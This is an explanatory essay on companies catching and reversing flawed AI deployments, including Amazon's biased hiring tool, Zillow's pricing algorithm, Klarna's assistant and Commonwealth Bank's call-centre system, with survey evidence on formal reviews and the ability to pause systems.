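Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had begun building software in 2014 to score job applicants. Amazon trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it marked down applications that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". By 2015, Amazon's staff had discovered that it wasn't treating men and women equally. They corrected how it treated the terms they had found, but couldn't be sure it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. The company disbanded the team by early 2017. Amazon said its recruiters never used the software to evaluate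 candidates, although Reuters' sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations.

Amazon's case is a counterexample to the idea that companies overlook harm to outsiders. About a year after they started, its engineers found a pattern that no rejected applicant could have detected. The software was experimental and the business didn't yet depend on it, which probably made it easier to look for a problem and to abandon it.

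Companies have also reversed course when the software cost them money. Zillow, an American property website, started buying homes in 2018 and relied partly on algorithms to estimate what they would sell for. It closed the business in November 2021, after writing down the value of its homes by $304 million in one quarter, because it couldn't predict prices well enough. The Swedish payments company Klarna said in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality. Klarna kept the assistant but began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

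Employees can provide evidence that managers have misjudged the effects of an AI system. In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The workers' union said that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering staff overtime to cope. In August the bank reversed the cuts and admitted that its assessment had been wrong. It corrected the mistake within weeks partly because the employees who had done the work were still there to object.

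There is some survey evidence that formal checks can change decisions before anyone is harmed. In EY's survey of 202 decision-makers, 92% of the companies that formally reviewed AI projects found problems, and the reviews led to changes in deployment decisions, according to Neely. IBM surveyed 1,667 senior AI leaders and found that those with the best results were almost four times as likely as the others to be able to adjust or pause an AI system without major disruption, according to ITPro's *UK tech leaders are implementing AI faster than related governance*. This doesn't show that the ability to pause improves results, because well-run companies may be better at both.

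Companies probably catch and quietly fix their own mistakes with AI tools more often than lawsuits and investigations suggest. A company that finds a biased tool before a customer or journalist does has little reason to announce it. The public learned about Amazon's biased tool only because people familiar with the project spoke to Reuters.
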